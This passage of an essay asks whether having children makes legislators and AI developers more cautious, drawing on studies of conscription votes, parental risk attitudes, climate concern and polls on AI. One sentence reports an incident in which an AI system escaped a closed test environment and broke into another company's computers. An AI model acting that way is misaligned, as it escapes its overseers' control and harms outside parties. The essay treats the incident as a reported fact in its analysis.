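McGuirk and colleagues calculate from these estimates that 30 of the 88 votes in which a majority favoured conscription would have gone the other way if every legislator had had a child at risk. One was a vote on a 1970 Senate amendment that would effectively have ended the draft.

The danger to any one son was fairly small. The armed forces inducted about 15% of the men who registered, and about 1.2% of those who served died in battle, so a registrant's chance of dying that way was about 0.2%. A legislator's son could often avoid even that risk, for instance by joining the National Guard, and according to one source only 26 legislators' sons served during the Vietnam War. Votes changed without a large risk of death, though injury, lost years and the trouble of avoiding the draft also mattered.

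A weakness of McGuirk and colleagues' comparison between sons and daughters is that it counts sons as exposed even if they were up to four years too young for the draft, and four years is the cutoff that gives the largest effect. Among legislators whose children had already reached draft age, the difference between sons and daughters was only 2 to 5 points and not statistically significant. They explain this by noting that a 22-year-old daughter may have a husband who could be drafted, while a 15-year-old almost certainly does not. Consistent with this, legislators who had only daughters supported conscription less often when a daughter was of draft age (61% of the time) than when none was (67%).

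Another of their tests avoids the problem by leaving daughters out. It compares legislators with one son just below the upper age limit to those with one son just above it. Support for conscription was 18.8 points higher among those whose son was just too old. A daughter's passing the same age made no difference. This makes the explanation about sons-in-law more believable and suggests that legislators were also concerned about a man who was not their own child, either for his own sake or because his death would leave their daughter a widow.

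### Learning, interest and love

McGuirk and colleagues found that legislators became more likely to vote for conscription after their youngest son passed the upper age limit. The increase from one year before to one year after was 12.7 percentage points, compared with legislators whose youngest child was a daughter passing the same age. With further controls, the increase was 12.5 points and only marginally significant. It was still about 12 points after three years, then shrank without disappearing. If having a son at risk had led legislators to read the casualty lists more closely, talk to soldiers and conclude that conscription was bad for the country, they should have kept that view once their sons were too old to serve.

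This is good evidence that most of the effect did not come from learning. Other people's sons could still be drafted, and whatever the legislator had learned about the draft was still true. McGuirk told Tufts Now, his university's news site, that a politician's ideology was unlikely to have changed in so short a time, but that what the politician personally stood to lose from war certainly had. The paper calls the motive "pure self-interest".

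That label owes more to the paper's model than to the votes. In the model, a legislator's preferred vote is

*V* = *α*₁*M* + *α*₂*P* + *α*₃*F* + *θR*,

where *M* is what the voters want, *P* is what the party wants, *F* is the legislator's own fixed ideology and *R* is whatever is best for him privately at the time. The other letters are weights that add up to 1. A son's safety cannot belong to *F*, because the danger to him ends on a particular birthday, so it goes into *R*, where a favour from a weapons manufacturer would also go. But a father's love for his son need not change on that birthday. What changes is how the love bears on a vote about conscription.

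The reversal therefore shows that *θ* is greater than zero, but it doesn't show what *R* contains. One father might vote against the draft because he could not bear the grief of losing his son, another because he wants his son to live, and a third because he thinks he owes his son protection. All three would vote against conscription while their sons were eligible and could return to supporting it once their sons were safe. Their concern is partial, since they give their own sons' safety more weight than that of the young men who are still liable. We cannot tell from these votes whether that concern is prudential, moral or neither.

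Another possible explanation is attention. While his son could be called up, a father may think about the war every day and imagine what it does to other families too. When his son is safe, he thinks about it less. His vote changes even though he hasn't forgotten what he learned and never reasoned selfishly.

Legislators' votes on the draft are a poor test of whether a son's good is part of his father's own, because a drafted son might die and leave his father to grieve for decades. Even a strict hedonist has a reason to prevent that. Better evidence would come from legislators who were gravely ill and did not expect to outlive the war. If they too voted to protect their sons, fear of long bereavement could hardly explain their votes.

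Some of the paper's other results fit badly with narrow self-interest. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were significantly less likely to win re-election. If they lost their seats because of how they had voted, they gave up something they wanted for themselves. McGuirk and colleagues can account for this because their model divides politicians into good ones, who always do what voters prefer, and bad ones, who will sacrifice office for a large enough private benefit. By that definition, a man who loses his seat to keep his son out of the trenches is a bad politician. That may well be right, since voters did not elect him to protect his son, but it doesn't show that he acted out of self-interest.

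A single vote also did little to protect anyone. Suppose a legislator had one chance in 100 of deciding a bill that exposed his son to a 0.2% risk of death. Voting against it would cut the son's risk by one in 50,000 on average. A father who defied his party for so small a gain may have valued his son's safety extremely highly, or he may have made no calculation and been unable to bring himself to vote to send his own son to war.

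### Daughters and women's issues

Research on legislators' daughters suggests another way children might influence votes. In *Female Socialization*, Washington (2008) found that among members of Congress with the same number of children, each additional daughter made a member more likely to vote liberally, especially on reproductive rights. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that in one comparison of interest-group scores, members with two daughters and no sons scored 18 points higher than those with just one daughter. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

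Washington thought that raising daughters had changed what these politicians believed. An early version of her paper attributes the effect to personal ideology rather than voters' wishes. *Family Ties?*, a later study of Congress, describes her argument as being about growing sympathy with women. In the draft model's terms, daughters would have changed *F*, whereas draft-age sons changed *R*. If so, a father's concern for his own child could broaden into concern for other people's children, and could continue after his own child was out of danger.

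Washington's finding has not held up well. Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, examined 20 Congresses, starting in 1981, and found that daughters had little or no effect on votes about women's issues. They reproduced Washington's result for the years she studied, 1997 to 2005, but found a positive effect in no other period. They also reproduced Mia Costa and colleagues' finding of no effect between 2007 and 2017. Growing party loyalty does not explain this pattern, because daughters would then have mattered most in the 1980s, when Congress was less polarised, and they did not.

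This is a reason for caution about any single natural experiment, including the one on the draft. The draft result has stronger support, since it covers four wars over nearly 60 years, and having a draft-age son lowered legislators' support for conscription in the First World War, the Second World War and the Cold War. The stakes were also higher, because conscription could send a legislator's own son into battle within months, and few votes on women's issues threatened his daughter with anything comparable. If the difference between the two results is real, parents in Congress responded much more to a direct threat to their own child than to a general association between their child and a group of people.

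### Caution after a first child

Extinction would also kill the parent, so it matters whether people become more careful with their own lives when they have children. Görlitz and Tamm (2015), in *Parenthood and Risk Preferences*, used a long-running German survey in which people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. During the study period, 1,243 respondents had a first child. Cautious people may be more likely to have children, so the study compared each person's answers over time to avoid mistaking that difference for an effect of parenthood.

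In the first year after the birth, women's ratings were 0.6 points lower than they would otherwise have been, and men's were about 0.4 points lower. These declines were moderate, roughly a quarter and a fifth of the usual spread between people. The declines began about two years before the birth, presumably because people settle down when they are planning a family. The effect faded as the child grew older and was no longer statistically significant after about five years for men and about 12 for women. A second child made no further difference.

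A young child's need for her parents explains this pattern better than a count of the lives at stake. If the parents had been counting lives, a second child should have made them more cautious still, and a 15-year-old should have mattered about as much as a baby. A child's need gives her parents a reason to stay alive for her sake, and that reason weakens as she learns to manage without them. It doesn't apply to extinction, because no child would survive to need her parents. A parent could therefore become much more careful about motorcycles without becoming any more worried about a danger that would kill the whole family at once.

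What people say about risk may also differ from what they do. In a later version of the study, *Parenthood, risk attitudes and risky behavior* (2020), Görlitz and Tamm again found that new parents described themselves as more cautious, but that parenthood did not affect how much risk they took in their working lives, perhaps because they needed the money.

Laboratory results can mislead in a similar way. Stavrova, Reitz and Evans (2022), in *Temporal dynamics of interpersonal trust during the transition to parenthood*, review experiments in which reminding parents of their role made them warier and less trusting of strangers. But when they followed 387 Dutch people who had a first child and compared them with similar people who remained childless, they found that the parents' trust in others gradually rose after the birth. Perhaps a reminder makes parents think of threats for a few minutes,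 but over years of relying on teachers and babysitters they learn that most people are decent.

According to Newswise's *Parents of newborn daughters take fewer risks, study suggests*, researchers at hospitals in the UK and Ukraine found that once parents knew their child's sex, those with daughters were almost twice as risk-averse as those with sons. Given the later history of Washington's result, it would be sensible to wait for a replication before giving much weight to such a large difference.

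### Climate change as a shared danger

Climate change resembles extinction more closely than the military draft does, because it threatens everybody's children and much of the harm lies decades ahead. According to what psychologists call the legacy hypothesis, becoming a parent makes people care more about climate change because they start thinking about the world they will leave behind.

In *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* (2018), Thomas, Fisher and colleagues used a British survey of 18,176 people to test whether having a child changes how people think and act on the environment. After having a child, people did slightly fewer things to protect it. Only first-time parents who had already been very concerned about the environment showed a small increase in their desire to live more sustainably.

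Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley, in *Does having children increase environmental concern?* (2020), followed 23,027 New Zealanders over seven annual surveys, during which 1,522 of them had a child. They asked people whether they believed climate change was real and caused by humans, and whether they were willing to change their daily routine or accept a lower standard of living to protect the environment, or had already done so. Having a child did not significantly change mothers' or fathers' answers to any of these questions. First-time parents became slightly more convinced that climate change was real, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Only about 400 of the births were first births, so the study could have missed a modest effect on new parents.

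New parents are short of sleep and time, so concern about the environment might grow only when the child is older. *From parenthood to planet care?* (Zoch and Kapelle, 2025) checked this with German data that included 3,746 births and followed parents for up to ten years afterwards. The share of parents who were very concerned about the environment or the climate stayed close to its level before the birth, falling by at most about 2 percentage points and later rising by about 1. Around the birth, fathers became less worried about environmental protection, while mothers became less worried about climate change. Parental love would not lead us to expect this pattern, and some of it may be chance.

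One study, *Valuing the Future*, compares people's attitudes before and after they become parents, and reports instead that parenthood increases support for climate policy for at least two years. This need not contradict the other findings, because supporting a policy takes no time out of a parent's day, whereas cycling to work or sorting the recycling does. But three large surveys in three countries found almost no change in general concern, which is surprising if parents start to count their children's future as soon as they have children.

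Parents could care about their children's future and still show this result. Someone who has always wanted children may have been thinking about their future for years, in which case the birth changes nothing. The surveys also asked about the environment in general, not about the parent's own child. And a parent who gives up flying makes almost no difference to the climate his daughter will live in, just as a single taxpayer in Jones's model can buy almost no safety from AI. So he may put his effort into things that will visibly help her, such as a house near a good school. Concern for one's own child tends to lead parents to act where they can help that child, and one parent can do little about a danger to all children at once.

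### Parents' opinions of AI

YouGov's *Parents of Children Under 18 Are More Likely to Say Parents Should Let Their Children Use AI Tools* found in two surveys from spring 2026 that parents in the United States are more enthusiastic about AI than other adults are.

| View of AI | Parents of children under 18 | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about advances | 34% | 21% |
| Excited about advances | 28% | 13% |
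| Expect a positive effect on their own life | 44% | 27% |
| Approve of parents allowing children to use AI | 30% | 13% |

More of these parents thought AI would worsen the education of children born this year (37%) than thought it would improve it (30%). But the figures don't support the idea that having children makes people more wary of AI as a whole.

Comparing parents of young children with other adults doesn't show that having children makes people more optimistic either, because the two groups differ in many ways, including age. In an earlier YouGov poll, 60% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. "Other adults" include most retired people and many people in their early twenties, so parents could seem more or less worried for reasons unrelated to children. Parents' views also vary with age. According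 to Capita's *Parents fear AI but the risk to families is not evenly distributed*, 27% of parents aged 18 to 33 thought AI would improve their family's economic prospects, but just under 10% of those over 45 did.

Pollsters also ask parents mostly about everyday harms. In Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026), at least 84% of parents were concerned about each risk listed, but these were risks like false information, impersonation and misuse of data. Teenagers were less worried about them, and 59% thought AI would help society in the long term, compared with 40% of parents. So European parents are more pessimistic than their own teenagers, while American parents are more optimistic than other adults. Neither comparison shows how parents would weigh a small chance of extinction against a large benefit.

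YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported in 2026 that 41% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 79% were concerned about technology's effect on children's development. Both parents and non-parents seem more likely to worry about what technology is doing to children now than about whether it might one day kill them.

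### From the draft to extinction

McGuirk and colleagues could measure the effect of having a son at risk by comparing legislators who had sons with legislators who had daughters. Extinction allows no such comparison, because it threatens sons and daughters of every age and no legislator's family is more exposed than another's. Even if all parents in Congress voted more cautiously for their children's sake, a study of this kind would find no difference between them. Researchers could instead compare parents with childless legislators, but people usually choose whether to have children, so the two groups may differ in many other ways.

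The draft also exempted the legislators who voted for it. In 1917 Hubert Stephens, a congressman from Mississippi, proposed making members of Congress liable to serve, and the House rejected the idea by 130 votes to 86. Most legislators did not risk being drafted themselves, so a draft-age son gave them a personal stake. But even a childless legislator who cares only about himself has a strong reason to avoid extinction. Because that stake is already large, having children may change fewer votes on extinction risk than having draft-age sons did on conscription, even if the children matter just as much to their parents.

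The climate surveys suggest that parents barely react to a danger with no date and no particular victim. Legislators with children may therefore respond less to AI than they did to conscription, even though a 5% chance of extinction would be 25 times a draft registrant's chance of dying in battle. During conscription, the army published its casualty lists, and a father knew the month in which his son would become eligible. Estimates of extinction risk are guesses about something that has never happened.

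How soon parents expect a danger may therefore matter a good deal. The draft result includes legislators whose sons were up to four years below draft age. Wartime conscription lasted 4.6 years on average, so these parents looked ahead about as far as they had reason to. A senator who expects superintelligence within three or four years is in much the same position as a legislator whose son was three or four years below draft age. If he expects it in 40 years, he is closer to the new parents in New Zealand.

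Another difference is that the draft offered a legislator's son almost nothing in return for the risk, whereas a successful launch of superintelligence could give a child centuries of life. A mother whose son has an incurable illness may want it sooner for his sake. Parents who count their children's interests fully can therefore favor either an earlier or a later launch, and large effects in both directions could cancel out in a poll, leaving no average difference between parents and other people.

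How far the draft result applies to extinction also depends on what those fathers feared. If they voted as they did mainly to avoid outliving their sons, that motive disappears when everyone dies together, and their votes are weak evidence about extinction. If they wanted their sons to live, the same motive would apply to any danger that they believed was real and that their votes could affect.

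## Whether developers' children make them more careful

Many people who build advanced AI believe that it could kill everyone, and their decisions can make that more or less likely. If love for one's children makes anyone careful about extinction, it should do so for them. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers care about their children's lives at least as much as their own.
2. Extinction would kill those children.
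3. A developer with children therefore has more to lose from extinction than a childless developer in the same position.
4. People take more care to avoid a danger when they have more to lose from it.

If all four are true, developers with children will be more careful. Whether a father protects his son out of self-interest, love or duty hardly matters for predicting what he will do.

The first step, that developers care about their children's survival, is plausible. When economists asked parents what they would pay for safety, the answers implied that parents value a year of their child's life about as much as a year of their own. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, became a father in February 2025. Munis (2026), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine has ‘fallen to crap’*, quotes him as writing of his husband and son, "I love them more than anything".

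The second step is true by definition. The third counts only what the children could lose, not what they could gain. The fourth assumes that the developer believes in the danger and thinks his own caution would reduce it.

### What Bengio, Altman and Sevilla have said

The best-known example for the argument is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose work helped lay the foundations of modern AI. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports his view that people avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image, which psychologists call motivated cognition. Bengio said he had avoided such thoughts about his own research until it "exploded in my face thinking about my children" and whether they would have a future.

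Bengio had been a father for many years by then, and for most of that time his children had not made him worry about extinction. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, he could no longer tell himself that serious risks were far in the future, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026. His children seem to have made him worry once he thought the danger might arrive in their lifetimes.

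Bengio also told Wiblin that he could not sit and watch while there was "even a 1% chance that we all die". He was explaining why he works on a safety project that may fail, so he probably meant that a 1% risk is enough reason to act. If he meant that 1% is the most risk he would accept, his limit is far stricter than the 95% that a child could accept for the prospect of 1,400 years. He is still building AI through his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to develop systems that estimate what is true and have no goals of their own.

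Altman has spoken publicly at least twice about what fatherhood changed for him. In June 2025 he told Bloomberg that it had "totally rewired all of my priorities". When the interviewer asked how it had affected his view of building AI, he said many people had told him he would now make better decisions "for humanity as a whole". He added only that he "really wanted to get it right before" and still did (Smith, 2025, *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he’s a dad now*).

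In April 2026 Altman told the podcaster Laurie Segall that people often ask whether, as a father, he feels more responsible for not destroying the world. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her …*, he answered that his "highest order bit", or top priority, is not to destroy the world with AI, because nothing good about AI would matter if it did that. He said it was his feelings about algorithmic feeds and iPads in the hands of small children that had "changed hugely".

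Altman did not say in either answer that having a son had made him more careful about extinction. He may already have been as worried as he could be. The change he described concerns a harm he has watched happen to children slightly older than his own. This fits the polls in which more adults worry about technology's effect on children's development than about extinction.

The people who congratulated Altman assumed that a father's concern for his own child would benefit everyone. This is reasonable for extinction, because he can't protect his son from it without protecting everybody else's children too. It is less reasonable for dangers that a rich father can shield his own child from, such as poor schools or a shortage of jobs.

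Jaime Sevilla, who studies and forecasts AI at Epoch AI but does not build it, cites his family as a reason to favour faster AI development. He "selfishly" cares about his family, including older relatives, and whether explosive growth from AI comes in 10 years or 20 might make a big difference to their health. He would not endanger his family, himself and the current generation for a small reduction in the chance that AI goes extremely badly in the long term. He put the probability that AI is bad for humans overall at 15%, but he was less concerned about a violent takeover than about a few people gaining too much power and everyone else gradually losing influence. He also said that such a decision shouldn't be his alone.

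Bengio fears that AI will kill his children, whereas Sevilla fears that his older relatives will fall ill and die before AI can help them. Both want to protect their families, so knowing that a developer loves his family doesn't tell us whether he will want to build AI faster or slower, even if Bostrom is right that such concerns are "roughly a wash" across a whole population.

### What children add to the case for caution

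Children gain from a successful launch too. Altman told Segall that he loves the idea of his son growing up in a world where computers do anything he wants. The earlier calculations showed that if the only choice is to launch or never launch, a developer who expects to live 1,400 years if the launch succeeds will accept nearly the same risk with children as without them. So children rarely give such a developer a reason to abandon the project.

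A developer's children can still give him a reason to make what he is building safer. Suppose that two more months of testing would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.5%, and that success brings everyone 1,400 years of life. For a childless developer, the reduction is worth 7 expected years (0.005 × 1,400). For a developer with two children, each with a kin weight of 1, it is worth 21.

This triples the reason for testing, but the childless developer already had a very good one. If he is 40 and has a 0.25% chance of dying each year, waiting two months shortens his expected life by about half a year. The tests are worth 14 times that to him, even if he cares about nobody else. If he skips them anyway, it's probably not because he has too little to lose. He may not believe the figures, or he may care a great deal about being first, and becoming a father wouldn't necessarily change either.

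The children matter more if success brings only 100 years. The tests are then worth half a year to the childless developer and a year and a half to the father of two, while either loses only a few weeks by waiting. Suppose that a two-month delay would lose the company its lead, and that the developer would give up a year of his life to keep it. He will then skip the tests if he is childless but run them if he has two children. This is the best version of the argument that having children makes developers more cautious. If it is right, some parents will test for longer and spend more on safety, but they will carry on with the work.

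### Rivals who may launch anyway

A developer may accept all this and still think that holding back would not protect his daughter. Suppose he puts the risk of extinction at 10% if he launches and 15% if a less careful rival does, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the rival will launch if he doesn't. Suppose also that whoever launches first can prevent any later launch. If he holds back, his daughter faces a risk of 13.5% (0.9 × 15%) instead of 10%, so the more he loves her, the more reason he has to launch. With the same extinction risks for each launch, holding back would be safer for her only if the rival's chance of launching were below two in three.

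The answer reverses if his launch would not stop the rival's. If the rival still has a 90% chance of launching after he does, and the two risks are independent, his daughter faces a total risk of about 22% if he launches and nearly 9 percentage points less if he holds back. So far, no company has stopped its rivals by releasing a model first. A superintelligence might be able to stop them, but if a developer relies on this and is wrong, his launch adds to the risk to his daughter's life.

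In both versions, having children multiplies whatever difference the developer thinks his restraint would make. If he thinks it would make none, his children give him no reason to hold back. Many people in the industry seem to think something close to this. Bengio told Goldman that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic believe they must remain at the frontier to do any good with AI. He told Wiblin that competition makes it rational for each company to cut corners on safety, although the result is bad for everyone. Parfit's parents face the same problem when each helps their own child.

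A parent who understands the trap should want rules that bind every laboratory. Altman asks for something like this in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), where he calls for common standards among AI companies and for cooperation on safety between the United States and China. A worried father might well ask for these things, but so might an executive who wanted a reputation for responsibility and expected nobody to agree. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, critics think OpenAI and Anthropic stress the dangers partly to invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies. A company's requests for regulation are therefore weak evidence of its motives, unless it accepts limits that work against its interests.

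### Motivated belief

A father who suspects that his work could kill his daughter can relieve the worry by changing his work or by persuading himself that the danger is small. Persuading himself is much easier, especially if he owns shares in the company. Thinking about his children ended Bengio's motivated dismissal of the risk, but he was a professor who could turn to other research without giving up a company. For someone with more to lose, having children could strengthen the wish to believe that AI is safe.

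There is so little evidence about the size of the risk that a developer could lower his own estimate without noticing that he had a motive to do so. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, puts the risk at between 10% and 20%, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling".

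Disbelief can't explain everyone's behaviour, though. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI pursue intended goals, agreed publicly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Elon Musk, who has many children and his own AI company, has put the risk as high as 20%.

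Some of these people may have good reasons to stay. If Hubinger's research makes extinction less likely, he protects any child better by doing it than by resigning. But people whose work mainly makes AI more powerful can offer the same defence if they believe their company is safer than the others. That belief may be motivated even when they are candid about the danger. Bengio thinks that competitive pressure leads companies to see their own work as inherently beneficial. In the example of the less careful rival, the case for launching depended entirely on the developer's belief that his own system was 5 percentage points safer. Developers at several laboratories may each believe that theirs is the safest, though only one can be, and conclude that they should press on for their children's sake.

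### Evidence that would show an effect

Companies sometimes slow down. In August 2026 ThePrint reported that the release of OpenAI's Astra model depended on new safety checks, even though Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". Fortune reported that OpenAI has also paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. Astra was on the market by mid-September, though.

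Altman had been a father for about 18 months by then, so these decisions are consistent with the argument. But he told Fortune that the company's biggest wake-up call was an accident in which an AI system escaped from a closed test environment and got into another company's computers. The accident explains the timing better than fatherhood does. It may have frightened him more because he has a son, but we can't tell from one man's history.

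Altman's interviews also don't settle whether having children makes him more careful. *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes *The AI Doc*, a documentary whose director questioned the heads of the leading companies while expecting his first child. Ostrovsky judges that they spend most of their screen time "reciting talking points". After someone allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, Altman published a photograph of his family and said he hoped it would dissuade the next attacker. There is no reason to doubt that he loves them, but he was also writing for an audience. He used to write letters every night for his children to read when they were older, until his lawyers told him to stop. Those letters would probably have been better evidence of his motives than his public statements.

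Developers can also understate their fear in public. Coxon says that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. So an outsider can't correct for the bias by assuming that developers always exaggerate the danger or always play it down.

Comparing developers with and without children would be misleading for another reason. In *Movie Review*, the blogger thezvi reports that many of the people in *The AI Doc* who fear extinction said they would not have a child today, while nearly all the optimists said there had never been a better time. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were among those who favoured having children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hesitant. According to the reporter Yoonseo Lee, he said there was too much uncertainty and people should do whatever they had already planned. If the most frightened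 developers put off having children, childless developers could be more cautious on average than parents, even if having a child made every parent more careful.

Researchers could avoid this problem by following the same employees before and after a first child, as Görlitz and Tamm did with the German public. They might also compare couples whose first round of fertility treatment succeeded with couples whose first round failed, since much of the difference is luck. They would need to record sacrifices, such as arguing for a delay that reduces a bonus, moving to a less prestigious safety team or resigning before shares can be sold. The leading companies have enough staff for such a study, though few of those people decide when to launch. The study should record ageing parents as well as children because, if Sevilla's reasoning is common, some employees will become less eager for speed after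 their parents die.

Politicians may be easier to study, because they vote on the record and don't compete to build AI. Some voters now fear extinction too. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who came across the warnings while walking home from dropping her children off at elementary school. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators on what he calls AI's "extraordinary dangers". Politicians seem to have said little in public about how their own families affect their views on AI, but the votes on conscription suggest that their actions would be more informative than their statements.

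Many legislators are too old to be planning children but the right age to become grandparents, and they don't choose when that happens. If Congress votes repeatedly on measures like Sanders's, researchers could check whether members become more likely to support them after their first grandchild is born, compared with colleagues of the same age and party who don't have one yet.
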